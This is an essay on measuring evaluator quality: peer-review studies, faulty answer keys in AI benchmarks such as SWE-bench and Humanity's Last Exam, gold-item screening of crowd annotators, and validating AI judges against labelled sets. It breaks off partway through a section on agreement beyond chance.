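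The researchers judged whole models by the *area under the curve*. This is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen acceptable review as more likely to be acceptable than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, with ties counting half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The figure of 65% to 71% for British doctors' examination marks and sanctions is the same statistic.

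Callaham and Tercier's models scored 0.52 and 0.53. Pairing each of the 189 unacceptable reviews with each of the 2,667 acceptable ones gives about 504,000 pairs. The first model ordered about 262,000 of them correctly, and random guessing would have ordered about 252,000 correctly.

These figures look slightly too low given the odds ratios. If 57% of the acceptable reviews came from university hospitals, the same as the share of referees who worked there, an odds ratio of 1.85 implies about 42% for the unacceptable ones. That difference alone should give an area of about 0.58. Perhaps the odds ratios give more weight to people who reviewed rarely. Either figure would give an editor almost no help in choosing between two referees.

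The result applies only to people who were already refereeing for the journal. Applicants needed publications, editors had dropped those who were regularly bad, and only 7% of the reviews were unacceptable, so range restriction may hide some of the value of credentials, as it does with licensed doctors. The study gives no reason to think that somebody with no research experience would referee equally well. It suggests that further credentials add very little among people who already meet the journal's standards, and editors usually choose from such people.

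### Four earlier studies

Callaham and Tercier found only four previous studies of what predicts a good review. In the first, Stossel sorted a year of reviews at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* by the referee's rank and reputation, and the high-status group had the smallest share of good reviews and the most refusals. Kliewer found that review scores at a radiology journal fell with the referee's age, most steeply at about 60, and had no significant link with academic rank. At the *BMJ*, Black found that younger referees and those trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but the two traits together explained 2% of the variation in quality.

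Evans's result looks much stronger, but its headline figure describes only about eight people. A referee under 40, from a top American institution, known personally to the editor and unaware of the authors' identity had an 87% chance of writing a good review, compared with 7% for a referee with none of these traits. Only 4% of the 201 referees had all four. The 87% is also a fitted value from a model, and the summary mentions no test on new reviews. Knowing the editor may have helped because editors know who is conscientious, or because they judge people they know more kindly.

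The one recurring finding is that younger referees get better scores. Callaham and Tercier found this in their data before adjustment. Their abstract also lists youth among the significant predictors, but their account of the adjusted results does not.

### Why scores fall with experience

Callaham and Charles McCulloch later studied nearly 15,000 reviews that the journal had received over 14 years. Individual referees' scores fell by about 0.04 points a year, and 92% of referees got worse (Davis, *That Certain Age*, 2011). The journal's average stayed level only because new recruits scored higher than the referees they replaced. An editor notices a change of about half a point, and the average referee would take 12.5 years to decline that much (Retraction Watch, *Do peer reviewers get worse with experience*, 2010).

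Houry and colleagues say the score rates how useful a review is to the editor and the authors. A reader commenting on Davis's post objected that a brilliant senior scientist who glances at a paper and correctly says to reject it would get a bad mark, because he hasn't told the authors how to improve it. Referees report that their reviews get shorter with experience and focus more on methods and larger issues. Callaham told Retraction Watch that motivation was the key factor and admitted that he no longer explains his concerns in as much detail as he used to. So the decline could mostly reflect less effort in writing the review, with little change in how often the referee is right. An editor working outside her specialty would still be worse off, because an unexplained verdict gives her no reasoning to check.

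The same doubt applies to all the results on credentials, because none of these researchers established whether the referees' verdicts were correct. Professors might be better than junior colleagues at spotting false results even if their reports are no more helpful, and these data could not show it.

### Training and mentoring

If credentials don't identify good referees, a journal might try training its referees. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a Cochrane systematic review, pooled ten randomised trials of workshops, checklists, feedback and mentoring. Training had little or no effect on how editors and others rated the reviews. In the one trial that counted detected errors, trained referees found an average of 3.25 out of nine, and untrained referees found 2.7. Cochrane has little confidence in most of these findings, partly because the trials were small and it is unclear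 whether the ratings measure review quality accurately.

In a mentoring trial, *Annals* paired some new referees with volunteers from its top 5% for their first three manuscripts, and both members of each pair reviewed the same paper. The 24 mentored referees averaged 3.5 and the 22 others 3.4. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.4 worse to 0.6 better, so the trial does not quite exclude a gain that an editor would notice. When 32 people had taken part, the mentored group had been about a point ahead in the first year and level in the second, according to Science News' *Peer review*. That lead was probably chance, since it is absent from the final scores for the first three reviews. Written feedback did no better, and Callaham told the same meeting that it had made poor referees worse.

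### Choosing reviewers by a sample of their work

The remaining option is to judge people by their past reviews. In *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, García-Doval (2007) asked Callaham whether one good review predicts another. Callaham (2007), in a reply under the same title, said that he had not examined this as thoroughly, but that good referees on average stay good for many years, though a modest proportion deteriorate and need watching. An editor can use this method only for people who have already reviewed for her.

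Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, chose reviewers by asking candidates for a test review. They collected 19 unpublished or little-known manuscripts that had no public reviews, and recruited students and recent graduates, nearly all from five leading American universities. Each candidate reviewed one paper as if for ICML, and 134 finished. The manuscripts' authors rated the reviews where they were willing, and the research team or an outside expert also read them. None of these judges saw the candidates' records. They picked 52 candidates, all of whom joined the reviewer pool for ICML 2020.

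Choosing by record would not have picked the same people. Of those invited, 37% had reviewed before and 12% met ICML's usual criteria for volunteers, compared with 36% and 13% of all who finished. At the conference, senior organisers rated each review from 1 to 3 without knowing which reviewers came from the experiment. Ratings averaged 2.26 for the novices and 2.08 for the regular pool. Regular reviewers from the same five universities averaged 2.11, so the universities don't explain the gap.

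Other things might explain the novices' better ratings. They had three papers each, compared with an average of 5.4, and the papers matched their interests better. They also had a mentor and extra reminders, and for most of them it was their first big conference. First-time reviewers also got better ratings at NeurIPS 2020, another large AI conference, although by a smaller margin. The novices' reviews were two-thirds longer, which may sway a busy organiser whether or not the content is better. The most serious gap is that the 82 candidates who were turned down never reviewed for ICML. If they would have done as well as the 52, the test review did not pick out better reviewers, and the gain came from enthusiasm and good treatment.

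The judges also had no list of the flaws each test review should have found. The experiment therefore replaced credentials with their opinions of whether a sample of work was good, not with a known-answer test.

### Junior researchers with a checklist

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) tested reviewers against an answer key. The study used 119 reports of randomised trials that had been through ordinary refereeing at 24 medical journals. Pairs of experts in systematic reviews made the key by deciding, for each report as first submitted, whether each of eight items from the standard reporting checklist was complete and whether the main outcome differed from the one registered in advance. Then 119 junior researchers, who had never refereed a randomised trial, each assessed one report with COBPeer, an online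 tool that breaks each item into yes-or-no questions and includes a training module.

| | Flagged, of 421 inadequate items | Flagged, of 650 adequate items | Correct per report, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers with COBPeer | 352 (84%) | 241 (37%) | 6.39 |
| The journals' usual referees | 80 (19%) | 131 (20%) | 5.03 |
| A reader who flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 5.46 |

The last row is calculated from the answer key. The usual referees did worse than someone who never opened the manuscript, because they flagged adequate items as often as inadequate ones. This is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because nobody had asked them to check these nine items, and the researchers counted silence on an item as a pass. They also had to judge the whole paper, while the juniors had one task and a tool designed for it. No senior referees used COBPeer, so we can't separate the effect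 of the tool from the effect of being junior.

The juniors' accuracy also varied by item. When checking whether a report gave its trial registration, they caught 89% of the inadequate reports and passed 95% of the adequate ones. When checking whether it described the treatment's harms fully enough, they caught 97% but passed only 8%, so they flagged nearly every report. Checking registration means looking for a number, but deciding how much detail about side effects is enough takes judgement, and the experts who wrote the answer key required less detail than the juniors did.

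## Where the known answers come from and how often they are wrong

Nobody can tell from the scores whether the junior researchers were too strict about harms or the experts who wrote the answer key were too lenient. Every known-answer test depends in this way on whoever supplied the answers. Test makers mostly get their answers from a mechanical check, later events, agreement among experts, or the ruling of one senior expert.

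### Mechanical checks

A proof checker such as Lean is the most dependable source of known answers, provided that the statement typed into it is the intended theorem. The looser equivalent in software is a test suite, a set of small programs that run a piece of code and compare what it does with what the developers expected. SWE-bench, a standard set of test problems from 2023, uses test suites as its answer key. Its makers collected bug reports that developers had already dealt with in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the old code but never sees the tests, and its fix counts as correct if it passes them.

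Those tests can fail correct solutions because developers wrote them to check their own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one task from Pylint, a code-checking tool. The task's tests call a function by a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a programmer who solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails.

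Automatically marked tests can still depend on people getting the answers right. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a program to compare a model's answer with one that a mathematician worked out. The marking program can also be faulty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, five model versions turned out to have solved a problem once Epoch repaired its grader in January 2026.

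### Later events

Some known answers come from later outcomes. A hospital can compare a radiologist's reading of a breast scan with the biopsy, or with whether the patient develops cancer in the following year. But outcomes arrive late, and they may be missing for the cases the evaluator got wrong. Suppose a radiologist catches 80 of 100 cancers, only the women she flags have biopsies, and half of the 20 missed cancers come to light during follow-up. The hospital then knows of 90 cancers and calculates her sensitivity as 89% instead of 80%.

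### Experts as the answer key

Many answers can't be checked by running a program or waiting for an outcome, so test makers ask experts. For GPQA, a 2023 benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, David Rein and colleagues recruited people who held or were studying for a PhD to write difficult questions in their own field. Other experts in the same field then tried to answer them. They gave the writer's answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later recognised. The remaining quarter includes both hard questions and questions whose official answers are doubtful, and separating the two would take still more experts. The experts' admissions of error are not fully independent evidence either, because a colleague's confident explanation can persuade an expert who was right.

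OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests replies to 5,000 conversations about health. Most of these conversations have no single correct reply, so OpenAI had 262 physicians write more than 48,000 criteria for good replies. A language model checks each reply against these criteria. A smaller version of the test uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on.

Agreement among experts makes an answer more reliable if they make different mistakes. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. If they all learned the same wrong thing in medical school, the majority is no better than any one of them. Dropping the cases on which experts disagree tends to make the test easier.

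When experts disagree about a question that has to stay in a test, test makers often let someone more senior decide. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *HLE-Verified*, their revision of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions from dozens of academic subjects. One question concerned a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was a rate below 1, because of small numerical differences between computations on the hardware. The revisers changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, though an engineer running the test might well see slightly less. They had to decide whether the question meant the rate in theory or in practice, and a different senior expert could have decided the other way.

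Known answers set by expert agreement or senior adjudication both rest on credentials. PhD students and graduates wrote GPQA, physicians wrote HealthBench, and reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had to have a graduate degree in their field. Testing evaluators against these answers still adds to what credentials show, because the experts can spend hours on an item that an evaluator will judge in minutes, and other experts can then check and correct their answers. But such a test cannot reliably identify an evaluator who is better than the experts who wrote the key, because that evaluator loses marks wherever the experts are wrong.

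### What auditors found in the keys

OpenAI had already tried to remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI re-examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description does not mention.

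The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which it picked because its model did badly on them. It means that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16%) are faulty, even though three experts had approved each one. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Most of the overly lenient tests are probably among them, because a test that accepts a wrong fix records a pass, which gives nobody a reason to check it.

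OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Some faults caused correct fixes to fail, while others let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

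The best pass rate on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were impossible, no model could have scored above 73%, even using the lower count of broken tasks, so models must have passed at least 56 of them. Weak tests could explain about 30 of those passes. To pass the others, models probably inferred or remembered something missing from the task description.

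Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After human review, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*), which together make up 42% of the set. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected set, while models ranked in a similar order.

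People still disagree about how many of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, describe every answer as "unambiguous and easily verifiable" in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of its agents and outside experts. According to Ríos's summary in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (2025), published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key listed oganesson. FutureHouse objected that laboratories have made only a few atoms of it and that it is probably a solid.

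An answer key that conflicts with the literature is not always wrong, since the benchmark's rules allowed questions from unpublished research. The makers ran their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset. A revised version of their preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), puts expert disagreement at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. So part of the dispute is about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong.

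The way the makers selected questions probably raised the error rate. They kept a question only if leading models failed it, and a model that answers correctly "fails" whenever the key is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. That leaves 190 sound questions. If the models match a wrong key only 5% of the time, about 48 of the 50 bad questions also survive, and the error rate rises from 5% to about 20%. The assumed 80% is plausible, because the makers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question and only about 13,000 stumped the models. Human reviewers then checked the remaining questions, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

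Zhai's team audited all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each one, several AI models tried it eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. Many of the 73% not accepted unchanged had faults only in the worked explanation, so fewer than 73% of the answers were wrong. In mathematics and biology, reviewers could usually tell whether a suspect answer was right. In engineering and the humanities, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the suspect answers remained uncertain, so the true error rate in those subjects is unknown.

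The team works for Alibaba, and Alibaba's Qwen models are among those it scored. Its in-house experts saw the models' attempts before deciding which answers were correct. If those attempts influenced the experts, the new answer key may include some of the models' mistakes, even as it corrects errors in the old one.

### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose that each item has only two possible verdicts, such as sound and flawed. Let *a* be an evaluator's true accuracy and *e* the share of items on which the key is wrong, and suppose that the two err independently. The evaluator earns a mark when both are right, which happens on a share *a*(1 − *e*) of the items. It also earns a mark when both are wrong, a share (1 − *a*)*e*, because with two possible verdicts two wrong ones must be the same. Its measured accuracy is therefore

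*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With *a* = 95% and *e* = 10%, this gives 0.855 + 0.005 = 86%. A flawless evaluator would score 90%.

The formula can also be written *m* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*, where *m* is the measured score, *e* is the share of known answers that are wrong, and *a* is the evaluator's true accuracy. Better evaluators still score higher as long as fewer than half the answers are wrong, but the gaps between them shrink. If 10% of the answers are wrong, evaluators with true accuracies of 95% and 90% would score 86% and 82%. If both take the same test, the tester needs about 1.6 times as many items to be as sure of the difference as with a correct key. A moderately faulty key is good enough for an editor who only wants the better of two referees, but not for one who wants to know how far to trust a referee's verdict. The benchmark audits fit this pattern. When Zhai's team corrected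 Humanity's Last Exam, seven leading models gained about 8 to 11 points each and kept their order, apart from a tie that the corrections broke.

On questions with many possible answers, two independent mistakes rarely produce the same wrong answer, so the second term is nearly zero and *m* is close to *a*(1 − *e*).

Errors in the key lower measured sensitivity more when flawed work is rare. If 50 of 1,000 manuscripts are flawed and the key wrongly lists 2% of the sound ones as flawed, it adds 19 sound manuscripts to the flawed list. A perfect referee flags the 50 flawed manuscripts, passes the 19 sound ones, and gets a measured sensitivity of 50/69, or 72%.

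All of this assumes that evaluator and key err independently. If *s* is the share of items on which both are wrong, then with two possible verdicts the measured accuracy is

*m* = *a* − *e* + 2*s*

The score overstates the evaluator's accuracy when the evaluator repeats more than half of the key's mistakes (2*s* > *e*). The table compares two invented evaluators on 1,000 items, 100 of which have a wrong key.

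| | Errs independently, truly 95% accurate | Repeats all the key's mistakes, truly 85% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator right, key right (mark) | 855 | 850 |
| Evaluator wrong, key wrong (mark) | 5 | 100 |
| Evaluator right, key wrong (no mark) | 95 | 0 |
| Evaluator wrong, key right (no mark) | 45 | 50 |
| **Score** | **86%** | **95%** |

The worse evaluator scores nine points higher, and adding more items of the same kind would only make the tester more confident in the wrong choice.

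OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter that the task description does not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model linked the parameter to a later release of Django, so it probably passed because its training data included the answer. Similarly, a human evaluator can gain marks by having learned the same mistaken rule as the experts who wrote the answer key, while a better-informed outsider would lose them.

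## Screening human annotators with hidden test items

An answer key can separate careful workers from careless ones even if it contains errors, and people who pay strangers to label data depend on this. These workers, called *annotators*, tag images, mark passages of text or choose the better of two chatbot replies. Many work through crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which offer small paid tasks to a large pool of people online. Employers usually know little about a worker's background, so tests serve much of the purpose that credentials serve elsewhere.

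### From the entry quiz to the running score

To join a labelling job, a worker often has to reach a set accuracy on a quiz consisting only of gold items. During the paid work, the platform uses hidden gold items to keep a running score. If the score drops below a threshold, the platform removes her and typically discards everything she has submitted, according to *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018).

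*Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014) describes one such job, in which workers marked disease names in summaries of medical papers. Of the 346 people who took the qualification test, 145 passed and annotated at least one summary. The hidden gold items then removed only one of them, after 24 summaries. That worker scored 0.62 on the F-measure, which combines the share of real disease mentions a worker marks with the share of the worker's marks that are correct. The average worker scored 0.764, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so a fair number of others probably did no better than the removed worker, although many had labelled too few summaries for a dependable score. Either the qualification test had already screened out most of the weak workers or the threshold for the hidden items was lenient.

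Some employers pay a bonus for a good score instead of expelling people for a bad one. Others use *visible gold*, telling workers how they did on a gold item right after they answer it. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, had workers draw a box around every face in photographs containing up to 14 of them. Accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. The researchers tried paying more for crowded photographs, paying bonuses afterwards, splitting up the task, having workers improve earlier workers' boxes, and visible gold. Only visible gold raised quality. The best version tested workers at the start and during the job, gave warnings and bonuses based on the results, and made the boxes 7.5% more accurate than using no visible gold.

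Employers can also retrain people who fail the test items. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) describes training tasks that workers repeat, with feedback, until they reach the required quality. Such training seems to help when the labelling tool is complicated, but the choice of training examples can bias workers' later labels.

### What a pass mark can separate

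Suppose a worker gets each gold item right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Her chance of getting at least *c* right out of *n* is

P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *c* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. The table applies this to a bar of 80%, first with ten items and then with fifty. The last row is someone who flips a coin on questions with two possible answers.

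| True accuracy | Gets at least 8 of 10 | Gets at least 40 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 99% |
| 80% | 68% | 58% |
| 70% | 38% | 8% |
| 60% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 5% | about 1 in 84,000 |

A ten-item test stops most people who click at random but is much worse at stopping mediocre workers. The share of weaker workers among those who pass depends on who applies. If half of 100 applicants are 90% accurate and half are 60% accurate, about 55 pass, and 15% of those are the weaker kind. If only 20 are 90% accurate and the rest are 60% accurate, 32 pass, and 42% of them are weaker. With fifty items, the weaker share is under 1% even in the second case.

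Retakes weaken the test further. A worker who is 60% accurate and may take a fresh ten-item quiz up to five times has a 60% chance of passing without any improvement. Repeated checks can also remove good workers. If an employer applies the bar separately to each new batch of ten gold items, a worker who is 90% accurate has a 48% chance of passing ten batches in a row. Scoring her on all the gold items she has answered so far, and checking after every tenth one, keeps the risk of wrongly removing her below 20%.

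### How many gold items to use

Every gold item costs money and produces no new label. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for numerical estimates such as prices. They assume that each worker's answers are off by a constant amount plus random noise. The employer uses *k* gold items to estimate that constant and subtracts it from the worker's other answers. If each worker answers *L* items in total, the average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

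(1 + 1/*k*) / (*L* − *k*)

More gold items give a better estimate of a worker's bias but leave her less time for other items. The best number of gold items is close to the square root of the total she answers, so a worker who answers 100 items should get about ten gold ones. Using one or fifty instead would make the error about two-thirds larger. If workers also differ in how erratic they are, the best number for 100 items rises to about 15.

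The square-root rule is a poor guide for tests with a pass mark, because Liu, Steyvers and Ihler keep every worker and adjust the answers. An employer who follows it for 100 items would use the ten-item test, which passes one in six workers who are right only 60% of the time. The rule would call for fifty gold items only if each worker answered about 2,500 items.

The number of gold items also affects how hard people work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model an annotator who chooses how much effort to make and earns a bonus for passing. On a short test, she must aim above the pass mark in case of bad luck. Luck matters less on a longer test, so she can make less effort. For a 90% chance of reaching a pass mark of 80%, for example, she must be about 88% accurate if there are ten gold items, but only about 84% accurate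 if there are a hundred. An employer who lengthens the test should therefore raise the pass mark. This assumes that workers know the pass mark and can fine-tune their effort, which is probably true only of people who do the job for a long time.

### Workers who recognise the test

The calculations above fail if workers know which items are gold. Making gold items is expensive, so employers tend to reuse a small pool, and Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues note that workers who see the same items again flag them. Workers can also spot gold items by comparing the items they were given, since most ordinary items go to only a few people while gold items go to everybody. A coin-flipper who already knows five of the ten answers needs only three of the other five, so his chance of passing rises from 5% to 50%. Employers can generate gold items automatically to make the pool too large to memorise.

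Gold items may also measure attention rather than skill. *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (2011) describes a project on Mechanical Turk that at first received many seemingly random answers, mostly from a handful of people. The researchers then made 20% of each batch of 50 comparisons gold, using comparisons on which earlier users had agreed almost completely, and cheating fell considerably. They also limited how much one person could do in a day and admitted only workers with a 95% approval rate on earlier tasks, so the gold items may not account for all of the improvement. Items that nearly everyone gets right are good for catching workers who aren't reading, but they are a poor test of whether an attentive worker can handle the difficult comparisons.

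### Certain answers and typical questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend gold items that have certain answers and resemble the rest of the data. Certain answers allow a short test to separate careful annotators from random clickers. If careful annotators prefer the first of two chatbot replies 99% of the time, a test that requires correct answers to five such questions would reject 97% of random clickers and pass 95% of careful annotators. If careful annotators split 60 to 40, the test would need about 300 questions to work as well. Resemblance matters because workers may take more care over an item that stands out, and because accuracy on unusual items may not carry over to ordinary ones.

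When the data are hard, hidden test items cannot both have answers that annotators agree on and represent the whole dataset. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) reports how often at least four of five annotators gave the same label on six tasks. On one image task they did so for 89.9% of items, so test items drawn from the agreed items would look much like the whole dataset. On a task with long texts and a guideline of more than 27,000 characters, they did so for only 44.8%, so test items drawn the same way would represent only the easier items, which make up less than half of the work.

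Liu, Cai and colleagues pick gold items with a reward model, a program trained to predict which reply people will prefer. They choose the questions on which the model is most confident and argue that these resemble the others because they come from the same dataset. The questions do share a format and perhaps subject matter, but the selection deliberately removes the difficult ones.

Their experiment could not show whether this matters. They recruited 90 people through Prolific, a platform for online studies and data work, and asked each to choose the safer of two replies in nine questions, two of which were gold. Half the participants got gold items that looked ordinary, and half got the same items with an added instruction to select a particular reply. Everyone knew that a bonus worth half the base pay depended on an attention check.

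| Type of gold item | Accuracy on the other seven questions, both gold items right | Accuracy on the other seven questions, at least one gold item wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking items separated good from bad annotators by 11 points, compared with 7 for the instructed ones. With 45 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. More importantly, the researchers had also filtered the other seven questions, keeping only those to which a reward model gave the accepted answer more than 90% probability. The experiment therefore compared very clear questions with fairly clear ones, and did not test annotators on questions where careful people disagree.

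Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision*, discuss the same difficulty for tasks such as telling bird breeds apart. They cite research on designing gold questions that are hard enough not to be obvious to workers but easy enough that a motivated person will usually get them right. This is a sensible compromise for measuring motivation, but an employer who wants to measure skill would need a second set of hard items, answered by experts and scored separately.

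### Whom AI developers hire

In the 2010s, builders of large image collections mostly used anonymous crowds. Kovashka and colleagues describe how Mechanical Turk workers confirmed what each picture showed in ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images. Where the categories were hard to tell apart, researchers trained and tested the workers first.

AI developers now also recruit people for what they already know. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* lists doctors, litigators and air traffic controllers among those they want. Mercor, a company that finds such people for AI developers, told CBS that its jobs pay $105 an hour on average, and one listing offered up to $350 for expertise in psychiatry. "Generalists", whose duties include checking AI output for errors, get $50. Mercor has more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers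 in its network and added 30,000 during 2025, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports that experts now make up 30% of Prolific's participants. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a more mixed workforce that also includes laid-off professionals and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find other work.

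These companies probably also test people, since Dagens PS mentions online complaints about unpaid tests and interviews that lead nowhere. But workers sign non-disclosure agreements and the advertisements usually don't name the developer, so outsiders cannot tell how much the tests count or whether they predict good work.

Professionals are hard to test with gold items because they write new problems themselves. According to Dagens PS, they write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems difficult enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answer. Nobody else has the answer to a new problem, and checking it takes another expert. Gold tests can be too expensive even when the tasks are fixed in advance. For *LMR-BENCH* (2025), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published research on language models, 30 specialists checked 40 papers. Three people checked each paper,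 so each specialist had four papers, at roughly five hours a paper. A ten-item gold test would have taken each of them about 50 hours, more than twice as long as the job, and would have cost over $5,000 per person at Mercor's average rate. The organisers instead relied on credentials, requiring each specialist to meet two of three conditions: a PhD or several peer-reviewed publications, two first-author papers at leading venues in the past five years, or experience as a reviewer (or comparable standing).

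Other research teams still test their candidates. For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking language models, supervisors in each subject set an examination and compared candidates' scores with their own reference answers. When the two differed, the supervisor read the candidate's comments to judge how serious the discrepancy was, which left room for well-reasoned disagreement. Annotators for *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* needed a bachelor's degree and two years' experience, and then had to perform well in a pilot round. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which gives a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators, recommends experts where possible but also allows researchers to weight each annotator by their score on a qualification test.

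### Whether a degree predicts good labels

Direct comparisons of degrees and test scores as predictors of label quality are hard to find. The closest is *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), in which a language model labelled evaluative language consistently more accurately than linguists in training and about as accurately as a senior researcher. The more experienced annotator was therefore more accurate on this task, but one senior researcher is a very small sample, and the result doesn't show whether a short test would have identified trainees who were just as accurate.

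Professional knowledge may matter less where written instructions can replace it. Two of the tasks in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* use medical text, and the researchers hired general annotators for them, reasoning that the guidelines spelled out the patterns to look for. At least four of the five annotators agreed on 80.1% of items in one task but only 61.1% in the other, where 5% of items had no leading label. The lower agreement is some reason to doubt that the guidelines were sufficient for the second task, although doctors might have disagreed just as often.

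Readers of published research often cannot judge how reliable the annotators were. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The papers stated how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of the tasks and what expertise the annotators had for 86.5%, but mentioned training for only 18.7% and language proficiency for 24.0%. Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output gave less detail than papers that built datasets, even though the evaluation papers' main claims often depend on those people's judgments.

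The researchers extracted these figures with a language model, which they first checked against 72 tasks that people had labelled and discussed until they agreed. The model matched the agreed labels 79.9% of the time, and two people working separately matched each other 79.2% of the time. Agreement was lower for recruitment and expertise, so the figures for those two are less certain. The researchers also note that annotators may have been trained even if a paper doesn't mention it.

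## Validating AI judges against labelled sets

Anyone who relies on an AI judge needs a check like the one Kunilovskaya's team ran on its language model. The check is similar to the quiz that a data-labelling firm gives new workers, but a model can be tested on a thousand items as easily as ten, so the number of trustworthy labels is the main limit on the test.

### From labels to a decision

The tester collects cases like those the judge will evaluate and gets an accepted answer for each, from people or an automated check. She then runs the judge on the same cases, counts its errors, and decides whether they are few enough for the intended use.

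An AI judge has to answer the same question as the human annotators it is compared with, and researchers often get this wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries that many researchers use to validate AI judges. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated each from 1 to 5. Later papers had judges score one summary at a time, or compare two, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One paper gave the judge no definition of fluency, and another used its own. A judge that disagrees with the annotators under those conditions may have been answering a different question.

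People should also label without seeing the judge's verdict, because seeing it pulls them towards agreeing with it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a judge to check whether the titles that models recommend exist in a catalogue, and acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose annotators label 100 replies and find ten of them flawed. The judge also flags ten, but not the same ten.

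| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators say flawed | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Annotators say sound | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| **Total** | **10** | **90** | **100** |

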